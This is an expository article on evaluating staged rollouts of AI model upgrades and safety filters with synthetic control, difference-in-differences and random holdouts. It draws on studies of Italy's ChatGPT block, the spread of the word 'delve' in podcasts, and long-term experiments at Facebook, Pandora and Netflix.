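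### A tutorial on model upgrades

In May 2026, freeCodeCamp, a free programming-education website, published a tutorial that applies the same idea to language-model upgrades. The tutorial uses simulated data for a software product with 50,000 users in 50 workspaces. Wave 1 (25 workspaces) gets a new model at week 20, while wave 2 keeps the old one through week 29. The outcome is the share of users whose task the model completes. The simulation raises that share by exactly 5 percentage points for wave 1 users after the upgrade, so readers can check the estimate against the true effect.

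The analysis averages the treated workspaces into one series and fits weights on the 25 wave 2 workspaces over the 20 weeks before the upgrade. Twelve of them get a noticeable weight. In the ten weeks after the upgrade, wave 1 averages 8.29 points above the weighted average of wave 2. Repeating the whole calculation on 500 random resamples of the users gives a 95 percent interval of 5.11 to 12.15. The estimate is about two thirds too high, and the interval excludes the true value.

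Two standard checks did not detect this problem. In the placebo test, the 25 untreated workspaces had gaps between −7.5 and +7.1 points, all smaller than 8.29. The p-value was 1/26, or about 0.038, the lowest possible with 25 donors. The leave-one-out test drops one donor at a time and refits the weights to see whether the result depends on a single donor. Its estimates ranged from 7.4 to 9.5 points.

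### Why the estimate was too high

The most likely explanation is that the two waves started at different levels. A companion tutorial from freeCodeCamp analyses the same simulated data with difference-in-differences and reports the averages. Before week 20, the model completed the task for 59.2 percent of users in wave 1 and 55.6 percent in wave 2, a difference of 3.6 percentage points. From week 20 to week 29, the figures were 64.3 and 55.5 percent.

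| Method | Estimated effect (points) | Implied rate in wave 1 without the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| True value in the simulation | 5.0 | 59.3% |
| Before-and-after | 5.2 | 59.2% |
| Difference-in-differences | 5.3 | 59.1% |
| Synthetic control | 8.3 | 55.9% |

The synthetic control implies that, without the upgrade, wave 1 would have dropped by more than 3 points, to almost exactly wave 2's average. Nothing in the simulation would have caused such a drop. The synthetic control had matched wave 1 before the upgrade partly by giving more weight to workspaces whose results were high by chance, and those results later fell back towards their usual level.

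This could happen because the completion rates are noisy. Each workspace has only about 19 users a week, so chance moves its weekly completion rate by about 11 points (one standard deviation) and its 20-week average by about 2.5 points. Among 25 workspaces with the same underlying rate, the highest average would be about 5 points too high, which is enough to put a wave 2 workspace above wave 1. With 25 weights to choose and only 20 weeks to match, the fitting procedure could easily fit this noise. The tutorial warns that this ratio of donors to weeks risks over-fitting, but the leave-one-out test it relies on to detect over-fitting could not reveal a problem that all the donors shared.

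An unusually high measurement tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, simulated one treated unit and 40 donors, with no treatment effect. When the treated unit's true average was one standard deviation above the donors', a placebo test with a 5 percent threshold gave a false positive in 16 percent of the data sets. The rate was 40 percent when the average was five standard deviations above and the noise was independent from one period to the next. Difference-in-differences with equal weights had a false positive rate of 4 to 5 percent throughout.

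The placebo test compares each wave 2 donor with other wave 2 donors, so its gaps do not include the difference between the waves. The test correctly detected that the upgrade had some effect, but it could not show that 8.29 was too large. The interval has a similar weakness, because every resample contains the same difference between the waves and the fitting procedure can again pick workspaces that fit well by chance.

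Using few donors also made the estimate noisier. One over the sum of the squared weights is about 7.6, so the blend is as noisy as an equal average of 7.6 workspaces, or about 146 users a week, compared with about 480 in the treated series. The typical weekly miss before the upgrade was 3.74 points, larger than the difference between the waves, so the fit is too loose to tell whether the blend had reached wave 1's level.

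More workspaces of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. *On the Properties of the Synthetic Control Estimator* (Ferman, 2019) proves that synthetic control can work with an imperfect fit if weights spread over a growing number of donors can reproduce the treated unit's sensitivities. But in the tutorial, spreading the weights more widely would bring the blend closer to wave 2's average, which is 3.6 points too low. More users per workspace would at least have exposed the difference, because the blend would have stayed visibly below wave 1 before the upgrade.

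freeCodeCamp attributes the high estimate to an upward bias that is typical of small, noisy donor panels. However, noise alone could have pushed the estimate either way. The error was upward because wave 1 started higher, and for a safety filter the same error could hide a real benefit. Suppose an operator starts with deployments that average 13 harmful responses per 10,000 requests, while those still waiting average 10. A blend of waiting deployments that had a run of bad weeks might match the 13. If the filter then removes 3, the treated deployments fall to 10, but the blend also falls back to 10 as its bad luck ends. The estimated effect is zero.

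As a default remedy, Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend subtracting each unit's own pre-period average before fitting the weights. The fit then depends on how the units' rates moved, so a donor no longer gets more weight because of a lucky average. Like difference-in-differences, this works only if the difference in levels would have stayed constant, as it did in the simulation.

These results are weak evidence about which method is best for a real rollout. Wave 2's completion rate changed by only 0.1 points after week 20, so there was almost no outside change for any method to remove, and even the before-and-after comparison was accurate. A fairer test of synthetic control would include a shock that affects some workspaces more than others.

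### What the tutorial's data represent

The tutorial opens with the "Global Rollout Problem", in which an operator upgrades all 50 workspaces overnight. But its data describe a staged rollout, in which half the workspaces wait at least ten more weeks. If both waves had received the upgrade at week 20, its effect would have cancelled out, and the same weights would have produced an estimate of about 3.3 points that was entirely error.

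Each user also appears only once, in the week they signed up, so each week of a workspace's history comes from different people. A workspace that starts to attract more experienced users would appear to have a better model. Because every week has new users, the simulated noise is probably close to independent from week to week, which is the condition where Illenberger and colleagues found the most false alarms. An operator that records the same customers every week would have a more stable history to match, though its traffic could still change as customers find new uses for the model.

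### Medicines in Sierra Leone

Researchers have used waiting sites to evaluate at least two real AI systems, neither of which was a safety measure. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that forecasts how much of each medicine a health facility will need and recommends how to divide the available stock. Sierra Leone's government previously used a spreadsheet, and officials reported that about 42 percent of facilities' requests went unfulfilled. Some facilities ran out while others had a surplus.

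In the second quarter of 2023, the government used the new system in 5 of the country's 16 districts, which it selected through a randomised schedule. The study compared 312 facilities in those districts with 746 in the other 11 over five quarters. Nobody recorded the patients who left without medicine, so the outcome was the amount of medicine that facilities gave out.

Chung and colleagues used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights both donors and earlier periods, and estimated that the system increased consumption by 19 percent. The estimate is about 2.5 times its standard error, which implies a p-value slightly above 0.01, although the paper reports one below 0.01. Ordinary difference-in-differences gave 21 percent, as did a comparison of facilities within 15 kilometres of a border between treated and untreated districts.

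The agreement between methods makes the result more credible, but it provides little evidence on whether weighting can correct for a badly chosen first wave. Because the schedule was random, the districts differed only by chance and the weights had little to correct. The study also randomised 16 districts, so it provides less independent evidence than it would have if it had randomised its 1,058 facilities individually.

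The government also set the untreated districts' supply of medicine before the new system allocated the rest, which protected the comparison. Otherwise, the treated districts might have gained medicine at the expense of their comparison group, which would have exaggerated the benefit. An AI operator would face a similar problem if filtered and unfiltered deployments competed for the same human reviewers.

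The government extended the system to the whole country the next quarter, which ended the comparison between districts. Chung and colleagues then used products as donors, comparing consumption of the products that the system allocated with consumption of 25 others that the government still allocated in the old way. This comparison gave an increase of 18 percent and could include the period after the national rollout. An AI operator might similarly compare a type of harm that its filter covers with one that it does not, provided the same outside events affect both.

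### An AI writing tool on Change.org

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) had fewer untreated sites to choose from. The petition website Change.org launched an AI writing tool in the United States, Great Britain and Canada at the start of October 2023, and in Australia about 11 weeks later. The main analysis used difference-in-differences with Australia as the only comparison. It covered about 280,000 English-language petitions from the 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool and the 11 weeks in which access differed.

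The tool lengthened the median petition, previously 110 words, by about 54 words (95 percent interval: 47 to 60). Petitions also became more similar to one another and used more complex language, but there was no sign that they did better. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by an estimated 2.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3.

Eleven weeks were enough to measure a large, consistent change in petition length, but not to tell whether comments had fallen slightly or stayed the same. Similarly, after adding a filter, the operator might soon see how many more requests the model refuses, but still be uncertain about the filter's effect on a rare kind of harm when the last wave begins.

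New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends differed too much from those in the treated countries for the main analysis. Corpus and colleagues used them with Australia in a supplementary synthetic control, which gave consistent results. So getting the tool late was not enough to make a country a good comparison, even on the same website. With only three donors, an ordinary placebo test for one treated country could not produce a p-value below 1/4. Any event that changed petitions only in Australia during those eleven weeks could also look like an effect of the tool.

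Australia's own launch offered a further check. The monthly share of petition titles containing the word "implement" rose from under 1 percent to 4 or 5 percent once people had the tool. The increase came in October in the three early countries and around December in Australia. To produce the same pattern, an outside trend in writing would have had to arrive on two different dates. A later wave can therefore serve as a donor before its launch and as a second test afterward.

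The company's earlier testing made the study harder. For 26 weeks before the full launch, an unknown share of users in the treated countries had access to changing versions of the tool. Corpus and colleagues excluded those weeks, which left a gap between the two periods they compared. An operator that tests a filter before wave 1 should record which deployments took part and when, so that an analyst does not treat those weeks as unfiltered.

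### Operators choose the order of the waves

Operators rarely randomize the order of the waves. According to the companion tutorial, product teams tend to start with workspaces that have engaged administrators, many users or a good relationship with the company. According to an August 2026 article in the same freeCodeCamp series, safety-sensitive features go to users whose risk profiles meet a threshold.

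An operator rolling out a safety filter might start with the most abused deployments to reduce harmful responses, or with those where a mistake matters least in case the filter blocks legitimate requests. In both cases, wave 1 is likely to react differently from later waves to a new jailbreak, which biases difference-in-differences estimates. If wave 1 contains all the most abused deployments, synthetic control cannot correct this bias either, because no weighted average of the deployments still waiting is as sensitive to the jailbreak.

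Estimates can also be biased if the operator chooses start dates in response to events. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider a factor model in which a unit's start date is unrelated to its noise in any period. This condition fails if an operator gives a deployment the filter earlier because it had a bad week. If that week was partly bad luck, the rate would have fallen anyway, and the filter looks more effective than it is. Ben-Michael and colleagues also analyse a model in which each period's outcome depends on earlier ones. Past noise can influence the start date in that model, but the analyst then has to match each deployment's recent history closely.

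Early waves may receive a different filter from later ones. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation* (2021) describes releases to fewer than half of users as a risk-mitigation stage, and considers what happens when engineers make minor changes to a feature during that stage. An estimate from wave 1 might then apply to a version that most of the fleet never gets.

Some of these problems are easier to handle if the operator records the rollout order and the reason for it before the rollout begins, and then records any later changes. The analyst can then compare treated deployments with waiting ones in the same risk group, provided the operator has left some in each group waiting. Randomising the order within each group would make the comparison stronger still.

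### The donor pool shrinks, then disappears

Even a well-ordered rollout allows only a short comparison. Suppose an operator adds the filter to 400 deployments in four waves of 100, at weeks 20, 24, 28 and 32. The table shows how many donors are available for each treated wave.

| Weeks | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–23 | 300 | Not yet treated | Not yet treated | Not yet treated |
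| 24–27 | 200 | 200 | Not yet treated | Not yet treated |
| 28–31 | 100 | 100 | 100 | Not yet treated |
| 32 onward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The operator can measure the filter's effect for twelve weeks in wave 1, eight in wave 2 and four in wave 3, but not at all in wave 4. Estimates for weeks nine to twelve therefore come only from wave 1. If the operator started with the riskiest deployments, those estimates may not apply to the others.

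The estimate can also jump when donors leave the pool. Suppose a treated deployment has 9 harmful responses per 10,000 requests. Its blend gives equal weight to a tutoring product in wave 2, with a rate of 20, and a coding assistant in wave 3, with a rate of 12. The blend predicts 16, so the estimated effect is −7. When the tutoring product gets the filter, only the coding assistant remains in the blend. The prediction drops to 12 and the estimated effect shrinks to −3, although the filter works as well as before.

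Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid such jumps by using only donors that stay untreated for the whole period of interest. On this schedule, a twelve-week study of wave 1 would use only the 100 deployments in wave 4 and leave out the 200 that were available for only part of that time.

Eslami (2026), in *Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption*, proposes a compromise that uses every donor until it is treated. When a donor is treated, the method shifts that donor's weight to remaining donors with similar histories, then refits with a penalty for moving far from those weights. In a pilot with 80 simulated data sets, a moderate penalty gave smaller average errors than either refitting freely each period or holding the weights close to their previous values. Eslami stresses that an analyst must still check whether the departing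 donors differ from those that stay. They probably will differ if the operator orders the waves by risk.

The comparison ends when the last wave gets the filter, whatever weights are used. The operator could delay that wave, but its users would then go longer without the filter, and a serious threat would be a reason to speed up the rollout. Attackers may also need months to find ways around a new filter. On this schedule, if the filter became less effective after week 32, the fleet would have no unfiltered deployments left for comparison.

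## The case for finding donors outside the fleet

A comparison with outcomes the filter never affects can continue for as long as someone records them, whereas a comparison with waiting deployments ends once they receive the filter. Some outcomes are usually unaffected even when an operator changes a system for everyone at once. A legal order may apply in one country but not in its neighbours, and a filter for malware requests may ignore requests about fraud. If the unaffected outcomes moved with the affected ones before the change, a weighted average of the unaffected outcomes can serve as the counterfactual.

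Researchers have used donors from outside the fleet to study ChatGPT, with countries as donors in one case and words in another. They measured how access to AI affects people, not how a safety measure affects a model.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access there. Access returned on 28 April. Nobody in Italy could serve as a donor, but people elsewhere in the European Union could, because they still had access to the product.

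*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses other EU countries as donors to study how Italians reacted to the block. It applies generalised synthetic control, which estimates the factor model itself. The data cover 25 countries, including Italy, on working days from 13 March to 7 April, which gives three weeks before the block and one week after it.

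They first looked at Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through another place, so that a user in Milan can appear to be in Paris. On the first working day after the block, Italian searches were 52.2 points above the estimated counterfactual. Over the week, the gap averaged 20.6 points. Google standardises this index separately for each country, so the figures show a sharp jump in interest but not how many people searched.

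Searches for VPNs don't show how many people used one, and Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use, so they turned to Tor, free software that hides a user's address by passing traffic through a network of relays. The number of Italians using Tor bridges, which are unlisted relays that firewalls find harder to recognise, rose by a little under 10 percent over the week, while the number using standard relays barely changed. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the paper's first version, gives the same estimates, with p-values of 0.039 for bridges and 0.856 for standard relays.

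The jump in searches was so large and sudden that it would have shown up with almost any reasonable set of donors. The Tor result depends more on the donors, and its p-value comes from simulating the fitted model's errors. An ordinary placebo test with 24 donors could not have produced a p-value below 1/25, or 0.04.

### Who counts as treated

The rise in circumvention changes what "treated" means. Italy as a whole received the block, but some Italians kept using ChatGPT. Suppose that a share c of users got around the block at no cost, and that losing access changes a user's output by L. The average change among users is then

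(1 − c) × L.

If losing access cuts output by 10 percent but 40 percent of users get around the block, the estimated fall is 6 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore treat their estimates of the block's effect on software developers as a lower bound.

That interpretation fails if getting around the block has its own cost. In their 2023 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that software releases by Italian developers with a listed employer or other organisation fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. They thought the developers had probably spent those days looking for ways to reach ChatGPT. If circumvention changes a user's output by K, the average becomes

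(1 − c) × L + c × K.

If L is −10 percent, K is −20 percent and c is 40 percent, the fall is 14 percent, which is larger than the effect of losing access.

An operator would face the same ambiguity if users learned to rephrase requests that its filter blocks. The average over all requests would show how much protection the filter gives in practice, but not how well it works on people who don't try to avoid it. Circumvention can also affect the donors. If an operator infers location from network addresses, an Italian using a VPN may appear in the French data and change the outcome there.

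### Three estimates of the effect on developers

Researchers have also used the block to study developers' work on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. These studies used difference-in-differences rather than synthetic control, but they also found donors across a border. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal. They chose France and Portugal because both share Italy's EU membership and data protection law, have similar incomes and do not have English as a main language. They also matched developers on their earlier activity.

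| Study | Comparison countries | Period | Estimated change in Italy during the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 version | Austria, France | Two working days before and two after | Releases fell by about half among developers with a listed organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in overall output; less experienced developers were about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day |
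| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output fell by 6.4 percent overall and by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of developers |

The results for inexperienced developers have opposite signs. The choice of countries is probably not the main reason, since France is in every comparison and Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they dropped each country in turn. The studies define experience and output differently. The length of the study cannot fully explain the disagreement about overall output. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to capture the cycles of software work, but their weekly estimates show output already 7.9 percent lower in the first week.

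When the block ended, output in Italy returned to its earlier level relative to France and Portugal, as one would expect if the block had caused the fall. Reviews, bug reports and discussions showed no clear change during the block, but rose 9.6 percent above their earlier level once it ended. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT freed up time for this work, but developers had the same access before the block. The weekly increase was also statistically significant only in the third week after access returned. Some other event in Italy may have caused the rise, and with only two comparison countries it is hard to tell how unusual such a divergence is.

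Bonabi and colleagues also tested whether VPNs had distorted their results. They repeated the analysis with only the first week of the block, assuming few people would have had a VPN by then, and got similar estimates. Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data undermine that assumption, because interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day.

### Words as donors

ChatGPT's original release had no such border, because people across the English-speaking world began using it within months. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the release changed how people talk, using words as units. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve", far more than people do, and many others about as often. If people pick up ChatGPT's habits, the words it favours should become more common in speech relative to the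 rest.

Yakura and colleagues' 2026 version covers 824,634 podcast episodes, about 737,000 hours of audio, published between January 2017 and April 2026. Because a host might read out a script that ChatGPT wrote, they trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech and kept only the episodes it classified as spontaneous. The outcome for each word is the share of each month's episodes that contain it.

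To measure how strongly ChatGPT favours a word, they asked OpenAI's models to edit texts that people had written. Each word's score is

ln[ p₁ / (1 − p₁) ] − ln[ p₀ / (1 − p₀) ],

where p₁ is the share of edited texts that contain the word and p₀ is the share of originals that do. A score of zero means that editing made no difference. "Delve" scored above 4, so the odds of finding it were more than 50 times higher after editing.

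Yakura and colleagues then built a separate synthetic control for each of 3,535 word stems. A stem groups forms such as "delve" and "delving". They chose the donors in three steps:

1. They removed the 20 words closest in meaning to the treated word. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", then "explore" becomes less common, and using it as a donor would exaggerate the rise in "delve".
2. They kept only the half of the vocabulary with scores nearest zero.
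3. From the remaining words, they took the 100 whose use over the previous six years had been most like the treated word's.

For "delve", the fitted blend was 24 percent "arc", 20 percent "dose", 16 percent "convey", 12 percent "trauma" and 11 percent "Mars", with six other words making up the rest. These words deliberately have little to do with delving, because the most natural comparison words are also the most likely to change when "delve" does. Choosing comparison countries involves a similar trade-off, since a close neighbour may share more of Italy's shocks but also receive more of its displaced users.

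### The rise and fall of "delve"

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
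| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |

In science and technology podcasts, the placebo p-value for the rise was 0.010 (1/101), the lowest possible with 100 donors. Yakura and colleagues also found a rise in a separate collection of 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, with the same p-value.

A single word could have become fashionable for other reasons, so the results for the whole vocabulary are stronger evidence. Of the 36 words in the top 1 percent of scores, 28 rose relative to their synthetic controls, 13 of them by enough for the 95 percent interval to exclude zero. Eight fell, two of them clearly. On average, growth in the use of these words sped up by about 7 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, compared with about 1 percent for the whole vocabulary. The average speedup was smaller for the top 5 percent, as expected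 if ChatGPT's preferences were the cause. However, the words ChatGPT most avoids did not become less common.

This pattern helps rule out other events as the cause. If scores are ignored, many words changed in frequency around the same date. "Pandemic" and "vaccine" became less common as COVID-19 receded, while "gpu" and "python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. A test based only on changes after November 2022 would have counted all of them.

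Yakura and colleagues also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months, chosen so that the 18 months after each date ended before the real release. The average change for the top 1 percent of words was close to zero for all of these placebo dates. The resulting p-value is 0.034, but neighbouring dates share 17 of their 18 later months, so the placebo dates amount to far fewer than 28 independent tests.

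The later fall in "delve" shows why long-lasting donors are useful. A study that stopped after 18 months would have reported a large rise and missed the reversal. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's models also changed, and when editing scientific abstracts, GPT-5 uses "delve" less than people do. But over three years after the release, the synthetic control is less reliable. "Delve" ended well below its synthetic control even in sports podcasts and the general sample, where there had been no clear rise to reverse. Speakers may have avoided the word there as well, or the donors may have stopped matching how use of "delve" would have changed without the release.

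### Low exposure is not zero exposure

A donor with a score near zero may still have been affected by ChatGPT. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT could affect all language and that they cannot rule out an effect on the donors. Their scores for the main analysis come from edited scientific abstracts, but most people encounter ChatGPT in conversation, where it may favour different words.

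The estimate compares the change in the use of "delve" with the change in the use of its donors. If ChatGPT had made the donors 5 percent more common, a measured rise of 44 percent would mean a true rise of about 51 percent, since 1.44 × 1.05 = 1.51. If it had made them 5 percent less common, the true rise would be about 37 percent. Yakura and colleagues argue that the gap would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences, because the words it favours would have risen more than neutral ones. That is enough to show that ChatGPT influences speech, but not to measure the full size of the influence.

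They also repeated the analysis without the first two screening steps, choosing donors only for their similar history. "Delve" still rose, but the p-value increased from 0.010 to 0.050. The finding therefore does not depend entirely on those steps, though the evidence is weaker without them.

A randomised experiment supports the proposed mechanism. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When the participants later described new pictures aloud, they used a word 58 percent of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23 percent if the chatbot had used its synonym. The experiment needs no assumption about donors, but it cannot show how much ChatGPT has changed speech in the wider world.

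### Outside donors for a safety filter

An operator could adapt the word study by using categories of harm as units. Suppose it adds a malware filter to its whole fleet on one day. The filter does not cover fraud, harassment or other harms, so their rates could be donors for the malware rate.

| Step in the word study | Equivalent for a malware filter |
|---|---|
| Score each word by how much ChatGPT favours it | Run the filter on stored conversations from before the launch, and record the share it blocks in each category |
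| Keep donors with scores near zero | Keep categories in which the filter blocks almost nothing |
| Remove words with similar meanings | Remove categories that blocked users might turn to |
| Check whether higher-scoring words rose more | Check whether harm fell more in categories that the filter blocks more often |
| Repeat the analysis with earlier dates | Pretend that the filter started in earlier months |

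Chung and colleagues used the same idea in their comparison between medicines in Sierra Leone. The approach works much better for a narrow filter than for retraining, because retraining may change the model's answers in every category, leaving none with low exposure.

The third step in the table matters because attackers can change their aims. Suppose the filter removes 7 harmful responses per 10,000 requests from the malware category, and some of the blocked users ask for phishing emails instead. If this raises the donors' blended rate by 2 per 10,000, the estimated effect is −9, which overstates the filter's benefit. If the blocked users instead leave the product, their other harmful requests disappear too, so the donors' rate falls and the estimate understates the benefit.

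The operator would also have far fewer donors than Yakura and colleagues did, so a placebo test would be less informative. Adding harmless topics such as recipes would not help, because their rates of harm are too low to match the malware rate.

An analyst could also measure harm outside the fleet. If a law required the filter in only one country, the analyst could compare reported fraud there with reported fraud in other countries, as the Italian studies did with activity on GitHub. But the effect may be too small to detect. If the model plays a part in 2 percent of fraud cases and the filter prevents half of those, reported fraud falls by only 1 percent. Even with six years of monthly data from before ChatGPT, Yakura and colleagues got a 95 percent interval for "delve" that was about 40 percentage points wide.

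## The case for keeping a random comparison group

An operator can set donors aside before a launch instead of searching for them afterward. It can pick a small group of deployments at random, called a holdout, leave them without the filter, and compare them with the rest. The holdout lasts as long as the operator is willing to keep it, and apart from the filter, it differs from the other deployments only by chance.

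People who run experiments at large online companies tend to favour keeping a random comparison group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities, and concludes that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". Companies usually test a change for three days to three months, then extrapolate. The workshop was about predicting long-term effects from such short experiments, not about synthetic control. But the same reasoning applies to any indirect estimate, because an analyst can't tell how good it is unless someone sometimes measures the long-term effect directly.

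### Why chance can replace a model of the shocks

Synthetic control uses weights to close the gap between treated units and donors in their sensitivity to shocks. Random assignment closes this gap on average, even if nobody knows what the shocks are or how sensitive each deployment is. It also balances every other trait on average, and it does not require outcomes to follow a factor model. In *A Design-Based Perspective on Synthetic Control Methods*, Bottmer, Imbens and colleagues (2020) base their analysis on random assignment, treating all potential outcomes as fixed and only the choice of what to treat as random.

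A single draw can still be unlucky. Suppose that sensitivity has a standard deviation of 0.4 across 400 deployments, and the operator holds out 40 of them. The chance difference between the two groups then has a standard deviation of

0.4 × √(1/360 + 1/40) ≈ 0.067.

If the intensity of jailbreak attempts rises by 3, the estimate will typically be off by 3 × 0.067, or about 0.2 harmful responses per 10,000, which is small next to an effect of 7. With only one filtered and one unfiltered deployment, the typical error would be 1.7.

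Drawing the holdout by lot also gives every unit an equal chance of treatment, as the placebo test requires.

### Effects that change after the first months

Facebook once ranked the feeds of a random group of users with fewer quality rules, in an experiment known as the "minimal integrity holdout". Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report that the biggest impact came from switching off the rules against clickbait and "ads farms". After one month, the group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, it was less active. Someone who looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality rules were reducing use of the site.

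YouTube had a similar experience when it lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

These figures measure product use, not harm, but they still show why the length of a comparison matters. In the four-wave rollout described earlier, no unfiltered deployments remain after twelve weeks. Facebook's reversal came sometime between one month and two years, so a twelve-week comparison could easily have missed it.

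The best evidence on timing comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that ran for 21 months from June 2014 and included almost 35 million listeners. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to hear different numbers of ads and kept each person in the same group throughout. The group with the most ads heard 84 percent more per hour than the group with the fewest.

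By the final month, each extra ad per hour had reduced listening time by 2.1 percent. The effect kept growing for 12 to 15 months, and a test lasting only a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. About 40 percent of the drop came from people who had stopped listening. Comparing only the remaining listeners would have missed that part, and the groups being compared would no longer have been random. An operator with a holdout should likewise keep counting customers who leave.

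*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2024) reports a later Pandora experiment that changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, while the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months.

### Other methods compared with the Pandora experiment

Goli and colleagues also asked whether Pandora could have learned the same thing without an experiment. They looked at the 18 million listeners in the control group, who all had the standard settings but still heard different numbers of ads, partly because advertisers wanted to reach some listeners more than others. The table shows the estimated percentage change from one extra ad per hour.

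| Method | Hours listened | Days active |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Simple regression | −3.5 | −1.1 |
| Regression controlling for age, postcode and earlier listening | −6.3 | −4.2 |
| Instrumental variable: average number of ads for the listener's age group and region | −11.5 | −8.9 |
| Experiment, only listeners active before it began | −2.3 | −2.1 |
| Panel regression, only listeners active before the experiment | −6.6 | −2.4 |

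The panel regression is the closest of these methods to difference-in-differences. It compares changes in each person's ads with changes in their listening over 20 months, which removes any fixed differences between people. Its estimate was close for days active but overstated the effect on hours almost threefold.

Goli and colleagues think the main reason is that advertisers limit how often one person hears the same ad. People who listen for many hours run out of eligible ads, so they hear fewer ads per hour. In the regression, this looks like an effect of ads on listening. Adding controls made the estimates worse, which no one could have discovered from the observational data alone.

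In the experiment, each extra ad per hour increased the share of listeners who paid for the ad-free version by about 0.14 percentage points. Observational methods got the direction wrong and suggested that more ads led to fewer paid subscriptions.

Goli and colleagues did not test synthetic control, and their panel had only two periods per listener, too few to fit useful weights. The source of the bias was also unusual, because people's own listening affected how many ads they heard. When an operator decides which deployments get a filter, a deployment's outcomes usually don't affect its treatment in this way, but they do if the operator gives the filter first to deployments that have just had a bad week.

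Other comparisons with randomised experiments leave the same gap. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) reports four comparisons on Twitter in which users chose their own treatment. Matching, regression adjustment and reweighting all reproduced the experimental results poorly. In a white paper written with academic colleagues, Bhargava and Chapsky (2016) compared 12 Facebook advertising experiments with several observational methods, including tests that match whole markets. These methods often failed to reproduce the experimental results, even with thousands of behavioural variables. Matching markets is closer to synthetic control than matching people is, but it does not necessarily fit a weighted average to a long history.

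An operator with a holdout could use it to test synthetic control. One analyst would estimate the filter's effect with synthetic control, using the waves of the rollout but not the holdout's data. Another would estimate it by comparing the filtered deployments with the holdout. If the two estimates agreed for several filters, the operator would have some reason to rely on synthetic control when it could not keep a holdout.

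### When two weeks are enough

Evidence from Netflix suggests that many experiments can be short. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, studied 1,098 test groups in experiments on Netflix's personalisation algorithms. They used each member's first 14 days of data to predict that member's average over 63 days. They reported that the predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95 percent of the time.

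That figure makes the predictions look better than they were. At two months, 79 percent of the changes had no statistically significant effect, so an analyst who always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. Of the changes that the two-week predictions would have launched, 79 percent also passed at two months, but the predictions found only 65 percent of all the changes that passed at two months. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. The predictions showed no significant effect for 86.5 percent of changes, while the two-month measurements showed none for 79 percent, so the two could have agreed at most 92.5 percent of the time.

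Still, no change launched on the basis of the predictions would have proved significantly harmful at two months. Most of the experts at the workshop also considered reversals rare, and Sigerson and colleagues cite a Microsoft team that found no experiment in which a significant effect changed sign. The exceptions they list include changes to content quality, which resemble a safety filter more than most product changes do. Two months is also short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust.

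Both of Netflix's measurements came from randomly assigned groups, so the results support keeping a holdout for a shorter time, but they do not show that an operator can do without one.

### Leaving people without protection

The most serious objection to a holdout is that it exposes people to harm the operator could have prevented. Suppose a fleet handles 100 million requests a week, and a filter removes 7 harmful responses per 10,000 requests. Holding out 1 percent of traffic would produce about 700 extra harmful responses a week, or about 36,000 a year.

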